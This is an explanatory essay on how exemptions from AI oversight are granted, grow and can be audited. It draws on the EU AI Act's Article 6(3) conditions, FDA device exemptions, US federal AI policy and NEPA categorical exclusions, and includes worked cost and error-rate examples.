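# Exempting low-risk AI uses from oversight: how exemptions are granted, how they grow and how they can be audited

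## What an exemption from AI oversight is

Most laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) require some systems to pass tests before anyone relies on them and to be monitored afterwards. The same rules usually include exemptions, which release other uses from these requirements because the people who wrote the rules expected those uses to do little harm. In school admissions, for example, a program that sorts applications by the grade applied for might be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants might not.

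The European Union's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, treats a program that sorts student applications differently from one that scores or ranks them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists the sorter as an example of a "narrow procedural task". It puts each application into a category fixed in advance, using what the form already states, and makes no judgement of the applicant. A program that adds a score or rank does not qualify as a narrow procedural task. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* page classes software that evaluates applicants as high-risk because its output directly affects a person's chance to study. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's main safety duties. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission says the duties for systems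 of this kind begin in December 2027.

The two programs are treated differently because a sorting mistake is easier to notice than a ranking mistake. If the sorter files a ninth-grade application with the first-graders', the clerk who opens the folder notices and moves it. But nobody would notice the ranker putting a strong applicant 212th out of 300, because there is no correct list to compare the ranking with. A program that marks down applicants from one neighbourhood will also do so every time. Sorting still carries some risk (an application could sit in the wrong folder past a deadline), and the European Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in the systems it would exempt.

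### Oversight, and what an exemption removes

Oversight consists of evaluation and monitoring, which the system's maker or an outside body may carry out. Evaluation means testing the system before use to find out how well it works and whom it might hurt. Monitoring means checking it during use for problems that the tests missed or that arose later.

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to evaluate and monitor their more consequential uses of AI. The testing must reflect the results they expect in the real world. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the output. Once the system is running, the agency must keep testing it and have people review it periodically, in case the system,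 its data or its setting has changed. For the school's ranking program, evaluation might mean running last year's applications through it and comparing the scores of children with similar records from different districts. Monitoring might mean repeating the comparison every autumn.

An exemption removes one or more of these duties from a use, a system or a model, but other law still applies. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempted about a thousand types of medical device from review before sale. Their makers still had to follow good manufacturing practice, label the product properly and list it with the agency, according to *FDA Finalizes List of 1003 Class II Device Types*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

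The exemption also depends on how the software is used. If a school builds the sorter into a larger system that ranks applicants, the European Commission would treat the whole as a single high-risk system.

### The forms an exemption takes

The broadest form of exemption is the exclusion, which lawmakers write into a law's scope so that the law never applies to the excluded uses. In 2016, for example, Congress removed certain software functions from the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. Vought likewise excluded AI in national security systems from the federal memorandum.

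An exempt category is a type of product that the law covers, but the regulator names the type and exempts every product in it. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the FDA proposed exempting electronic stethoscopes from review before sale, provided that they contain no algorithms and only amplify, filter and transfer sound.

Under enforcement discretion, the duty remains law, but the regulator announces that it will not enforce it. The FDA takes this approach to software that legally counts as a medical device but poses minimal risk, such as an app that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

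A self-declared exemption takes effect when the company or agency concerned decides that it qualifies. The school sorter would be exempted this way. Its provider, the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name, would assess it against conditions in the AI Act without needing an authority's approval first.

A waiver is narrower because it excuses one named system from a duty that still applies to the rest of its category. US agencies must follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular application after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

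A threshold exempts AI systems that fall below a set level on some measure. The AI Act sets one for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. Developers must evaluate models above that level for large-scale risks, but usually do not have to do so for models below it.

The forms also differ in who makes the decision and who else hears of it.

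| Form | Who decides | When | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Lawmakers, or the author of the policy | While drafting the rule | Anyone can read the clause, but nobody has to report a system that falls under it |
| Exempt category | The regulator, after at least 60 days of public comment in the stethoscope case | Before sale, for the whole type at once | The public sees the category, and the FDA receives a listing for each device |
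| Enforcement discretion | The regulator | At any time, by announcement | The public sees the announcement; the FDA expects no registration or listing of the software |
| Self-declared exemption | The provider, under the AI Act | Before the system goes on sale or into service | The provider registers the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for its written assessment |
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | Case by case, with a fresh certification every year | The White House budget office within 30 days, and the public through a summary |
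| Threshold | The rule-maker sets the level and the developer measures the model | During training or testing | Often nobody, if the figure comes out below the level |

Checking exempt uses later requires a list of them. The FDA has a list of exempt device types but none of the minimal-risk software, so it cannot count or sample those apps. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they reduced the information that providers of self-exempted systems must register but kept the registration itself, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

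A regulator can also use one form of exemption while it prepares another. FDA's *Intent to Exempt Certain Unclassified Medical Devices from Premarket Notification Requirements* (2026) took effect in June without prior comment, though the public can still comment. According to the law firm Knobbe's note *FDA to Drop 510(k) Requirements for Certain Low-Risk Devices*, the agency is using enforcement discretion to drop the review requirement immediately for thirteen product codes while it works on the formal rule.

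### Two ways to get it wrong

A rule-maker can spare a use that does harm, or burden one that would have done none. (The statistical names for these errors, Type I and Type II, are best avoided, since writers on regulation assign them both ways round.)

Harmful uses escape oversight in two ways. A provider may claim an exemption for a use that does not meet the criteria, which is a wrongful exemption, or the criteria may be so loose that a harmful use meets them. The EU's approach leaves some room for the second problem. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, but once a system meets one of them, the provider makes no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. An inspector who compares claims with the criteria can catch a wrongful exemption but will pass a harmful use that qualifies.

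The usual view in medicine is that a harmful approval is easier to notice than a mistaken rejection. *The Australian experiment*, a paper on how Australia decided which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for, sets out the reasoning in a table. People hurt by an approved procedure can be identified and traced, so that error corrects itself, while a mistaken rejection persists because the people who would have gained from the procedure can't be identified.

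A surgical patient knows about the operation and has a hospital record of it, but a person affected by exempt AI may not know it was used. Suppose a supplier registers its program as a sorter when it in fact ranks applicants. A child whom it places low gets the same letter as every other unsuccessful applicant, so the family has no reason to suspect software. Nobody ran the evaluation that might have shown a pattern, and nobody is monitoring the results, because the exemption removed those duties. An exempt use produces very little evidence, so a regulator can learn less from a clean record than it seems.

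The owner of a harmless but burdened product, by contrast, knows what the paperwork cost and can complain, and such complaints accumulate. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the science policy literature, interviewed authorities on regulation and collected 88 proclaimed cases of over-regulation. These are only allegations, and a firm that dislikes a rule has an obvious motive for making one, but they give legislators something to investigate. The contrast has limits. If the rules deter everyone from building a tool, it has no owner to complain, and some harms from exempt software will come out in lawsuits or the press.

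Health Canada has had the same problem with products it monitors lightly. Supriya Sharma of the department told parliamentarians, in remarks published by openparliament.ca, that these products "are low-risk, but they are not no-risk". She said the department usually investigates them only after a pilot project or when something comes to its attention, and that it was "definitely missing things".

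For AI, the gap extends well beyond exempt uses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that there is no standard way to track how people use AI and what happens as a result, and that many risks may appear only after release. They propose a system for reporting harmful events, with reporting compulsory at first only for severe, narrowly defined events. This could also provide some evidence about exempt uses, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the software.

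### Why exempt anything

The case for exemptions starts with the shortage of people to check AI uses. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's central technical body for AI, had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024. They describe the agencies that oversee technology as short of staff and money too.

An exemption can free inspectors to examine more of the higher-risk programs, but this benefit depends on programs being labeled correctly. Suppose schools use 1,000 admissions programs, 900 labeled as sorting applicants and 100 as ranking them, and inspectors can examine 100 a year. If inspectors pick at random from all the programs, they will examine about 90 labeled as sorters and 10 labeled as rankers. If sorters are exempt, inspectors can examine all 100 labeled as rankers. But if 45 of the 900 labeled as sorters actually rank applicants,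 inspectors picking at random would catch four or five of those in a year, and under the exemption they would catch none.

AdvaMed (2026), the trade association of the US medical device industry, likewise told the FDA that properly tailored exemptions let the agency and manufacturers "focus resources on higher-risk technologies". AdvaMed's members save money whether or not this happens, but the public gains only if FDA reviewers spend the time saved on riskier devices, which an exemption does not require them to do.

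A second reason for exemptions is to reduce compliance costs. In the Federal Register notice, the FDA lists as a benefit that firms will no longer have to spend time and resources on submissions for the exempt devices. The European Parliament and Council found in 2026 that the burden of complying with the AI Act was "heavier than expected". They attributed this to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. Part of the cost therefore came from poor preparation, and finishing the standards would reduce it without exempting anyone.

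Oversight also causes delay. A US manufacturer whose device needs this kind of review may not sell it until the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market. For a program that detects heart failure, the wait benefits patients. A similar wait for the school sorter would leave clerks filing by hand for another admissions season, to guard against mistakes they can see and fix themselves. Vought told US agencies that, as a general principle, risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk". On that view, an exemption is worth granting when the burden of oversight would outweigh the harm it prevents.

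Whoever runs a system of exemptions must first decide how to tell low-risk uses from the rest, and then how AI providers, device makers, government agencies and model developers can obtain exemptions under their different rules. After that, they must track how exempt categories grow, keep a public record, audit a sample, and penalise or withdraw exemptions that prove to be wrong.

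## Deciding whether a use is low-risk enough to exempt

A simple cost test gives a first estimate of whether oversight would cost more than the harm it prevents. It needs five numbers:

- n, the number of decisions the system makes in a year
- p, its error rate
- L, the average loss from an error
- r, the share of that loss that oversight would avert
- C, the yearly cost of oversight to the provider, the user and the regulator together

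The use passes the test if n × p × L × r is less than C.

Suppose schools in one region use the application sorter for 50,000 applications a year. It misfiles one in 1,000 (p = 0.1%), and each mistake costs the family and the school €500 on average. Oversight would prevent 60% of that loss (r = 0.6) and cost €150,000 a year. The sorter's 50 mistakes a year cost €25,000, of which oversight would save €15,000. Oversight would cost ten times what it saves, so the sorter should be exempt.

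If a national admissions service ran the same program on 2 million applications a year, mistakes would cost €1 million and oversight would save €600,000 of that, so the sorter should not be exempt. Monitoring more decisions would probably cost more than the original €150,000, but the cost would have to quadruple to change the answer. Oversight prevents €0.30 of loss per decision, so at a cost of €150,000 a year it is worthwhile above 500,000 decisions a year. An exemption that describes only what a program does, with no limit on how much anyone uses it, will therefore be wrong either above or below that volume.

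Current AI law contains no such calculation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems statistically, finds that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that the European Commission has published no method for calculating it. The paper interprets the Act as a balancing exercise, in which lawmakers leave a system unregulated when the burdens of regulation outweigh its benefits. This is close to the test above, but it also weighs the benefits of the system's purpose. If oversight would delay or block a useful system, that loss belongs in C.

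When r is very low, meaning that oversight would prevent almost none of the harm, even a dangerous use can pass the test. Passing then shows only that this kind of oversight is not worthwhile, and the right response may be a different kind of oversight or a ban.

### When the error rate is uncertain

The error rate is often the hardest of the five numbers to find, and the provider usually controls the evidence for it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider collects little data, observes no failures, and treats unobserved failures as impossible, so its estimated risk is zero. One cautious alternative they describe is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest error rate still plausible given the evidence.

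If a tester checks m randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/m, because a system with that error rate would pass all m checks only about 5% of the time. If the region checks 100 applications and finds no errors, the bound is 3%, the preventable loss could be as high as €450,000, and the sorter fails the test. With 300 clean checks, the bound falls to 1% and the possible loss to €150,000, which equals the cost of oversight. The region therefore needs slightly more than 300 clean checks to exempt the sorter.

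If the tester instead checks 1,000 applications and finds one mistake, the best estimate of p is 0.1% and the upper bound is about 0.47%.

| Decisions a year | Preventable loss at 0.1% | Preventable loss at 0.47% | Result when oversight costs €150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | €15,000 | €70,500 | Exempt on either figure |
| 200,000 | €60,000 | €282,000 | Exempt on the estimate only |
| 2,000,000 | €600,000 | €2,820,000 | Not exempt |

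A regulator could also use a lower bound, which would spare more harmless systems from needless rules. The choice of bound determines whether the provider or the people affected by the system bear the uncertainty. The upper bound seems the better default for exemptions because the provider can lower it by checking more decisions, while the people affected can do nothing about it. The objection is that testing is expensive, especially for small companies. In this example, though, the amount of testing grows with use, since a provider at any scale needs to check about 0.6% of a year's decisions and find no problems.

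The bound is valid only if the sample comes from real use and the checker can recognise an error, as a clerk can with the sorter. Nobody can count errors this way for a ranking program, so a provider that reports a low error rate for a ranking program is measuring something else.

Providers can also make a probability look small by choosing what it refers to. The sorter has a 0.1% chance of misfiling any one application but will almost certainly misfile at least one this year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

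### The criteria behind the numbers

Regulators usually work from written criteria instead of a formula. Article 7 of the AI Act lists eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list, and the FDA has its own factors for medical devices. Six criteria matter most for exemptions, and each can mislead when applied alone.

Severity comes first because L is an average, and an average can hide a rare disaster. A program that causes a €5 million loss once in ten million decisions has the same expected loss per decision as the sorter, €0.50, so it passes the test at 50,000 decisions a year. But a tester would need about 30 million clean checks to show that the disaster was that rare. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. They favour looking at severity first and estimating probability only for systems that could do serious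 harm, and they argue that the AI Act already works this way. For example, its ban on live biometric identification by police in public places has exceptions but does not depend on how likely harm is. Although high severity is a good reason to refuse an exemption, low severity is not enough to grant one, as their own example of social media shows. Each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so a regulator who set mild harms aside at the start would never add them up.

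Correcting the record of a decision doesn't always reverse its effects. If a program wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, an official can restore the payment in a minute, but the landlord may already have evicted the tenant. Under the AI Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

A third criterion is whether someone would notice an error, as the clerk does with the sorter, and could get it corrected. When translation software is used in asylum cases, an official who cannot read the original statement will not spot a mistranslation, and an applicant who does spot it may be in no position to object. Article 7 accordingly includes dependence on the outcome and imbalance of power among its criteria.

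Providers may also think they understand a system's failures when they have measured them at the wrong level. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications scored by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants by how they play online games. The company tried to remove bias from each of its models, and its researchers had found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment rules. Those rules treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data to analyze separately, about 11% failed the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants'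 applications. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true extent may be greater.

The same company, pymetrics, shows the problem with judging a system by its formal influence on the final decision, an issue that the AI Act's test of "material influence" also raises. Employers make the hiring decisions, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so the researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. How often staff overrule a program is better evidence of its influence than whether they are allowed to. Even a program with complete control over a decision may deserve an exemption, for example if it assigns meeting rooms.

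Finally, an error rate describes only the version that somebody tested, so an update can make it obsolete. Requiring fresh checks whenever the software, the form or the population of applicants changes is safer than exempting only software that never changes. An unchanged sorter will misread next year's forms if the ministry moves the box for the grade, and it will keep faults that an update would have fixed. For the regional sorter, a fresh check means a clerk looking through a few hundred applications.

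### Many small risks and shared failures

All of this assumes that someone judges each use by itself, so a large use can pass the test if it is split into smaller ones. Suppose the national service buys the sorter through 40 regional contracts of 50,000 applications each. Each region would have €15,000 of preventable loss and pass, although the total is still the €600,000 that failed before.

Whether the 40 exemptions are a mistake depends on how much oversight would cost. If each region needed its own €150,000 oversight programme, the country would spend €6 million to save €600,000, and the exemptions would be justified. If one €150,000 programme could cover all 40 regions, the exemptions would cost the country a net €450,000 a year. Since the regions run identical software, they can probably share much of the testing. A regulator should therefore count decisions across all users of the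 same software. Otherwise, a provider could stay exempt by dividing up its contracts.

Small harms may also affect the same person repeatedly, and a tenth rejection can do more damage than the first. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, its models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection everywhere was about as common as chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls back from employers. Part of the pymetrics result also arises because the company reuses a person's game results for 330 days.

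Nor did the company's models shut anyone out completely. When the researchers simulated 939 applicants against 495 models, even the least successful person received 52 recommendations. But applicants who applied more widely within a realistic range would need 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An employer assessing its own screening program would see none of this, because it sees only its own rejections. (The AI Act lists hiring systems as high-risk by default, so this is evidence about shared software in general, and not about software that is now exempt.)

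Shared software also changes how failures are distributed over time. If 100 exempt uses each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, on average one will fail that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 uses depend on one model and fail only when it does, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The expected number of failures is the same, so the cost test gives the same answer. But 100 simultaneous failures are likely to be much worse than 100 scattered ones, because people cannot switch to an alternative that still works.

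Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found that their errors tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which makes these figures harder to interpret. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites other evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting providers may overstate diversity. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixing models did not solve the problem either. Teams of AI agents wrote code with the same security flaws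 across different model families, which would let an attacker reuse one method on many programs.

Each buyer may still be choosing sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so diversity is possible, but ordinary training often fails to produce it. The practical answer is to record which model each exempt use depends on and to evaluate the model itself once many uses share it.

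### An override for unusual cases

US environmental law has long combined exempt categories with a check for unusual cases. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major actions. An agency can skip the longer studies for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. There are more than 2,000 exclusions, covering actions as different as staff appointments and building small fences.

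In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". An agency that wants a new exclusion must document its evidence. It can draw on past assessments that found no significant effect from similar projects. If those findings depended on a precaution, such as working only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should include the same precaution. The agency then consults the council and publishes a notice.

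A category that is harmless only "considerably more often than not" will contain some harmful projects, so officials are supposed to check each project for "extraordinary circumstances" before relying on the exclusion. A fence is usually harmless, but a fence across the migration route of an endangered species might not be. The Department of the Interior's current list of these circumstances, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Actions categorically excluded from further NEPA review*, has nine entries. On the Bureau of Land Management's *Categorical Exclusions* worksheet, an official answers yes or no to each entry and explains why.

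An AI version could use the same format. The provider would complete it before claiming an exemption and again after any major change. Several of the environmental triggers have counterparts in AI.

| Environmental trigger | AI counterpart | Example for the school sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effects on public health or safety | A credible route from an error to severe or lasting harm | A misfiled form delays a child's medical support |
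| Highly uncertain effects or unknown risks | Too few checked decisions to support the claimed error rate, or an untested update | The supplier replaces the model in August |
| A precedent for future actions | A trial that others are likely to copy | The ministry plans to extend the sorter to the whole country |
| A direct relationship to other actions | A model shared with many exempt uses, or output that feeds a larger system | Staff read applications in the order of the folders until places run out |
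| Significant effects on protected places or species | People who cannot opt out or easily object | Families who do not speak the school's language |

The form should also ask about yearly volume across all users and any harm already reported. A "yes" would lead to an evaluation of that use only, and the rest of the category would stay exempt.

How well this works depends on who may override a trigger. Interior's regulation requires further analysis if a project meets one. The Council on Environmental Quality is more permissive. If an agency's own rules allow it, the agency may still use the exclusion when it finds that significant harm is unlikely, or when it changes the project to avoid the harm, as long as it briefly records why. Department of Agriculture officials may consider the listed circumstances but do not have to, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Department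 of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026). The temptation to answer "no" would be even stronger for AI, since the company completing the form would often be the one that saves money. A regulator would need to receive the forms and check some of them.

The environmental lists have also become weaker on small effects that add up. In the Department of the Interior's *Existing Categorical Exclusions* (2022), one trigger was a direct relationship to other actions with "individually insignificant but cumulatively significant" effects. The current version refers only to other actions with potentially significant effects. The department also removed three triggers, including one for disproportionate harm to low-income or minority populations. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that this trigger came from an executive order that the president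 had since rescinded. A designer of AI exemptions should keep the older wording on cumulative effects because it covers cases like 40 small contracts for the same sorter.

### The objection that a right has no price

The cost test puts a price on every error, and some legal scholars regard any attempt to measure the value of a fundamental right as a contradiction. The European Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money.

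For example, suppose that all 50 of the sorter's yearly mistakes fall on the 2,500 applicants with a disability, because their forms have an extra page. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, but the rate for these applicants is 2%. The preventable loss is still €15,000, so the sorter still passes. By this calculation, the exemption leaves the public €135,000 better off, even though disabled children bear the entire loss.

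European law does not allow such a trade on cost alone. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that any limit on a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right. A cost comparison can help show that a limit is proportionate, but not that it respects the essence of the right. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, notes that risk-based rules differ on whether they accept compromises of rights, and compares the AI Act with early industrial regulation, which weighed safety against the danger of discouraging investment.

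The strongest argument for comparing risks to people's rights is that nobody can avoid doing it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that somebody must sort AI systems by risk unless every system receives the same scrutiny. A regulator that can carry out only 100 inspections a year is already choosing whose rights to check, and people can challenge its estimate of the risks more easily if it is written down. A weaker argument is that courts already attach sums to rights. One EU court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had transferred unlawfully. This argument is weaker because ordering compensation for a wrong doesn't permit anyone to commit it for a fee.

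Gasiola and colleagues also suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. A court adds to such a ranking each time it decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Ranking avoids the offence of putting a price on harm, but a rank cannot be multiplied by a number of decisions, so we cannot use it to tell whether 1,000 minor intrusions are worse than one serious one. A rough scale of severity would help, though someone would still have to decide how much worse each level is than the one below it.

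A more workable compromise is to check for rights first and weigh the harm from errors only for the uses that pass. A use that could discriminate, or otherwise affect the core of a right, would be ineligible for exemption however minor its errors seemed. This fits the severity-first approach, and it would keep the sorter that fails disabled children under oversight, provided that someone knew about the pattern. The 300 random checks that nearly cleared the regional sorter would include only about 15 disabled applicants, and at an error rate of 2% there is a 74% chance that all 15 would show no errors. The tester would have to sample disabled applicants separately to find the problem.

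## Claiming an exemption under the EU AI Act

A provider claims an exemption under the AI Act by answering legal questions about what its system is for. It first checks whether the Act applies, then whether the use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the use is listed, the provider can still claim an exemption if the system performs one of four limited kinds of task and does not profile people. The provider then writes down its reasons, registers the system and can start selling it. It does not have to show an error rate, a yearly volume or an estimate of harm.

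The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, on the legal blog datalawgy, the Act required them by 2 February. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, so some of the draft's distinctions may still change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

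One of the draft's examples can illustrate every step. A supplier sells visa offices a program that scans each application file, turns the pages into searchable text, sorts every document into a fixed folder such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates.

### Exclusions under Article 2

The Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could run a program on its own files without complying with the Act. If it lent the program to a visa office, the Act would apply to the office's use, because examining visa applications is civilian administration.

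The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes work on a product before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For example, a supplier can test a visa program on invented files without being subject to the Act, but the Act applies if it tests the program on live applications at a visa office.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. For example, an applicant can use a chatbot to organize their papers without taking on these duties, but the company that provides the chatbot keeps its duties as a provider.

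The open-source exclusion covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules for things like chatbots and AI-generated content. Publishing the code of a high-risk system therefore does not exempt its provider from the Act.

None of these exclusions fits the visa program, so its supplier has to look at Annex III.

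### Whether Annex III lists the use

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. It lists particular uses within each area, and a use that is not listed is not high-risk under this part of the Act. The migration entry covers AI that assists public authorities, or private contractors acting on their behalf, in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. The European Commission interprets "assistance" to include early steps, such as analysing documents before anyone decides the case. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions and books their appointments is outside the list because it does not help officials examine applications.

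Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This gives the provider a lot of control over the classification, which the European Commission tries to limit. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A general-purpose assistant also counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. A customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

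A provider whose system falls within Annex III but is exempt must still write an assessment and register. A provider that decides its system is outside Annex III does neither, so an authority would find no record of the decision. This gives providers of borderline products a reason to decide that their systems are outside the list. The distinction can be small. For example, the draft puts a program that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside the list, while a program that writes job descriptions can fall within it and then qualify for an exemption.

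The visa program falls within the list, so its supplier needs an exemption under Article 6(3). That route is closed to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product such as a medical device. (Legislators narrowed that group separately in 2026, by changing the definition of "safety component".)

### The four conditions

Article 6(3), which legislators added while negotiating the Act, exempts a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The conditions are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence the decision. The draft guidelines give examples of systems that meet each condition and systems that do not.

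| Condition | An example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writing a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Choosing the qualifications itself |
| Improving finished human work | Correcting the grammar of an asylum decision after the official has made it | Adding legal or factual grounds that the official did not state |
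| Detecting decision patterns | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones and reporting the differences | Proposing outcomes for open cases |
| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits official the relevant law and internal guidance | Recommending how to decide the case |

A narrow procedural task can happen while an official is assessing a case, but a preparatory task has to come before the assessment. Software that improves finished work may change the wording of a decision but not the position of the person the decision affects.

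The condition on decision patterns allows AI the most influence, because an official may reverse a decision in response to the AI's output. The European Commission therefore asks for a meaningful review by a person, who must consider everything that went into the original decision as well as the software's output. To make this possible, the software has to explain each discrepancy it flags.

The visa program qualifies for an exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. Suppose its next release also labels each document "useful" or "less useful". An officer with 40 documents and 15 minutes will probably start with those labelled useful and may never open the rest. If the program has wrongly labelled an employer's letter "less useful", the officer may miss the evidence that the applicant has a job to go home to. Because the label is a judgement about the evidence, the program loses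 its exemption, even though every document is still in the file.

In the draft's example, the program marks exact duplicates but is not allowed to filter out or hide documents. A program that deletes duplicates has a weaker claim to the exemption. Deleting an identical copy loses no information, but two bank statements that look alike may differ in an important date.

The European Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The list of conditions is exhaustive and there is no separate assessment of risk, so a provider cannot gain an exemption by proving that its system is harmless, even with 3,000 clean checks of its "useful" label.

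Sorting systems by task makes the rules easier to apply, but it can exempt tasks where mistakes are serious. The draft treats transcribing and translating interviews in asylum cases as preparatory, provided that the software doesn't judge credibility or suggest an outcome. But if the software gets a date wrong and the official cannot spot the error, an honest account may look invented. According to the Act's preamble, the output of a preparatory task should have very little possible impact on the assessment that follows. A translation of the applicant's main evidence seems unlikely to meet that standard, however neutral the software is.

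The same approach draws a fine distinction between programs that process data from applicants' phones. A program that extracts all the location data about a person's route, without prioritising any of it, could be preparatory. A program that uses the data to check the person's account of the journey is high-risk. The data is compared with the account in both cases, and the classification depends on whether the software or the official makes the comparison.

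None of the conditions limits how many people the system may affect. The visa program is exempt whether one consulate uses it or every consulate in the EU does. The cost test revealed the same weakness in the school sorter's exemption.

### Adding a human or splitting the system

The supplier might try to keep the "useful" label by requiring an officer to confirm it. The European Commission rejects this. A person's role can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a person does not change the system's purpose. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if human oversight also exempted a system, a provider could avoid all the other duties by complying with that one.

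Splitting the system into parts doesn't exempt it either. In one of the draft's examples, an AI program calculates how often travellers overstay by route and season. A second program, which is not AI, applies those rates to named travellers and picks some for extra checks. Neither program is high-risk alone, but the combination is, because it assesses the risk posed by a particular person.

The same rule applies to AI agents, which carry out a series of linked actions. An agent that files a visa applicant's documents, compares them with an earlier application and recommends a decision counts as one high-risk system, even though the filing alone would qualify for an exemption. A part of the system can keep an exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into output that materially influences the case.

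The supplier of the visa program may not know what a visa office connects to it. If the office feeds the folders into a program that ranks applicants, the two programs may form a single high-risk system that the supplier never designed. A contract could require the office to disclose such a change, but the supplier would still depend on the office to comply.

### The bar on profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Under the Act, which uses the definition from EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or movements.

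In two recruitment examples from the draft, the exemption depends on whether the program profiles people. An employer uses AI to look for inconsistencies in its past hiring decisions. If the data are anonymous and the program looks only at completed decisions, it qualifies as detecting decision patterns. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it is profiling them and loses the exemption. A provider that thought only about job applicants would miss the problem, because the program profiles the company's own staff.

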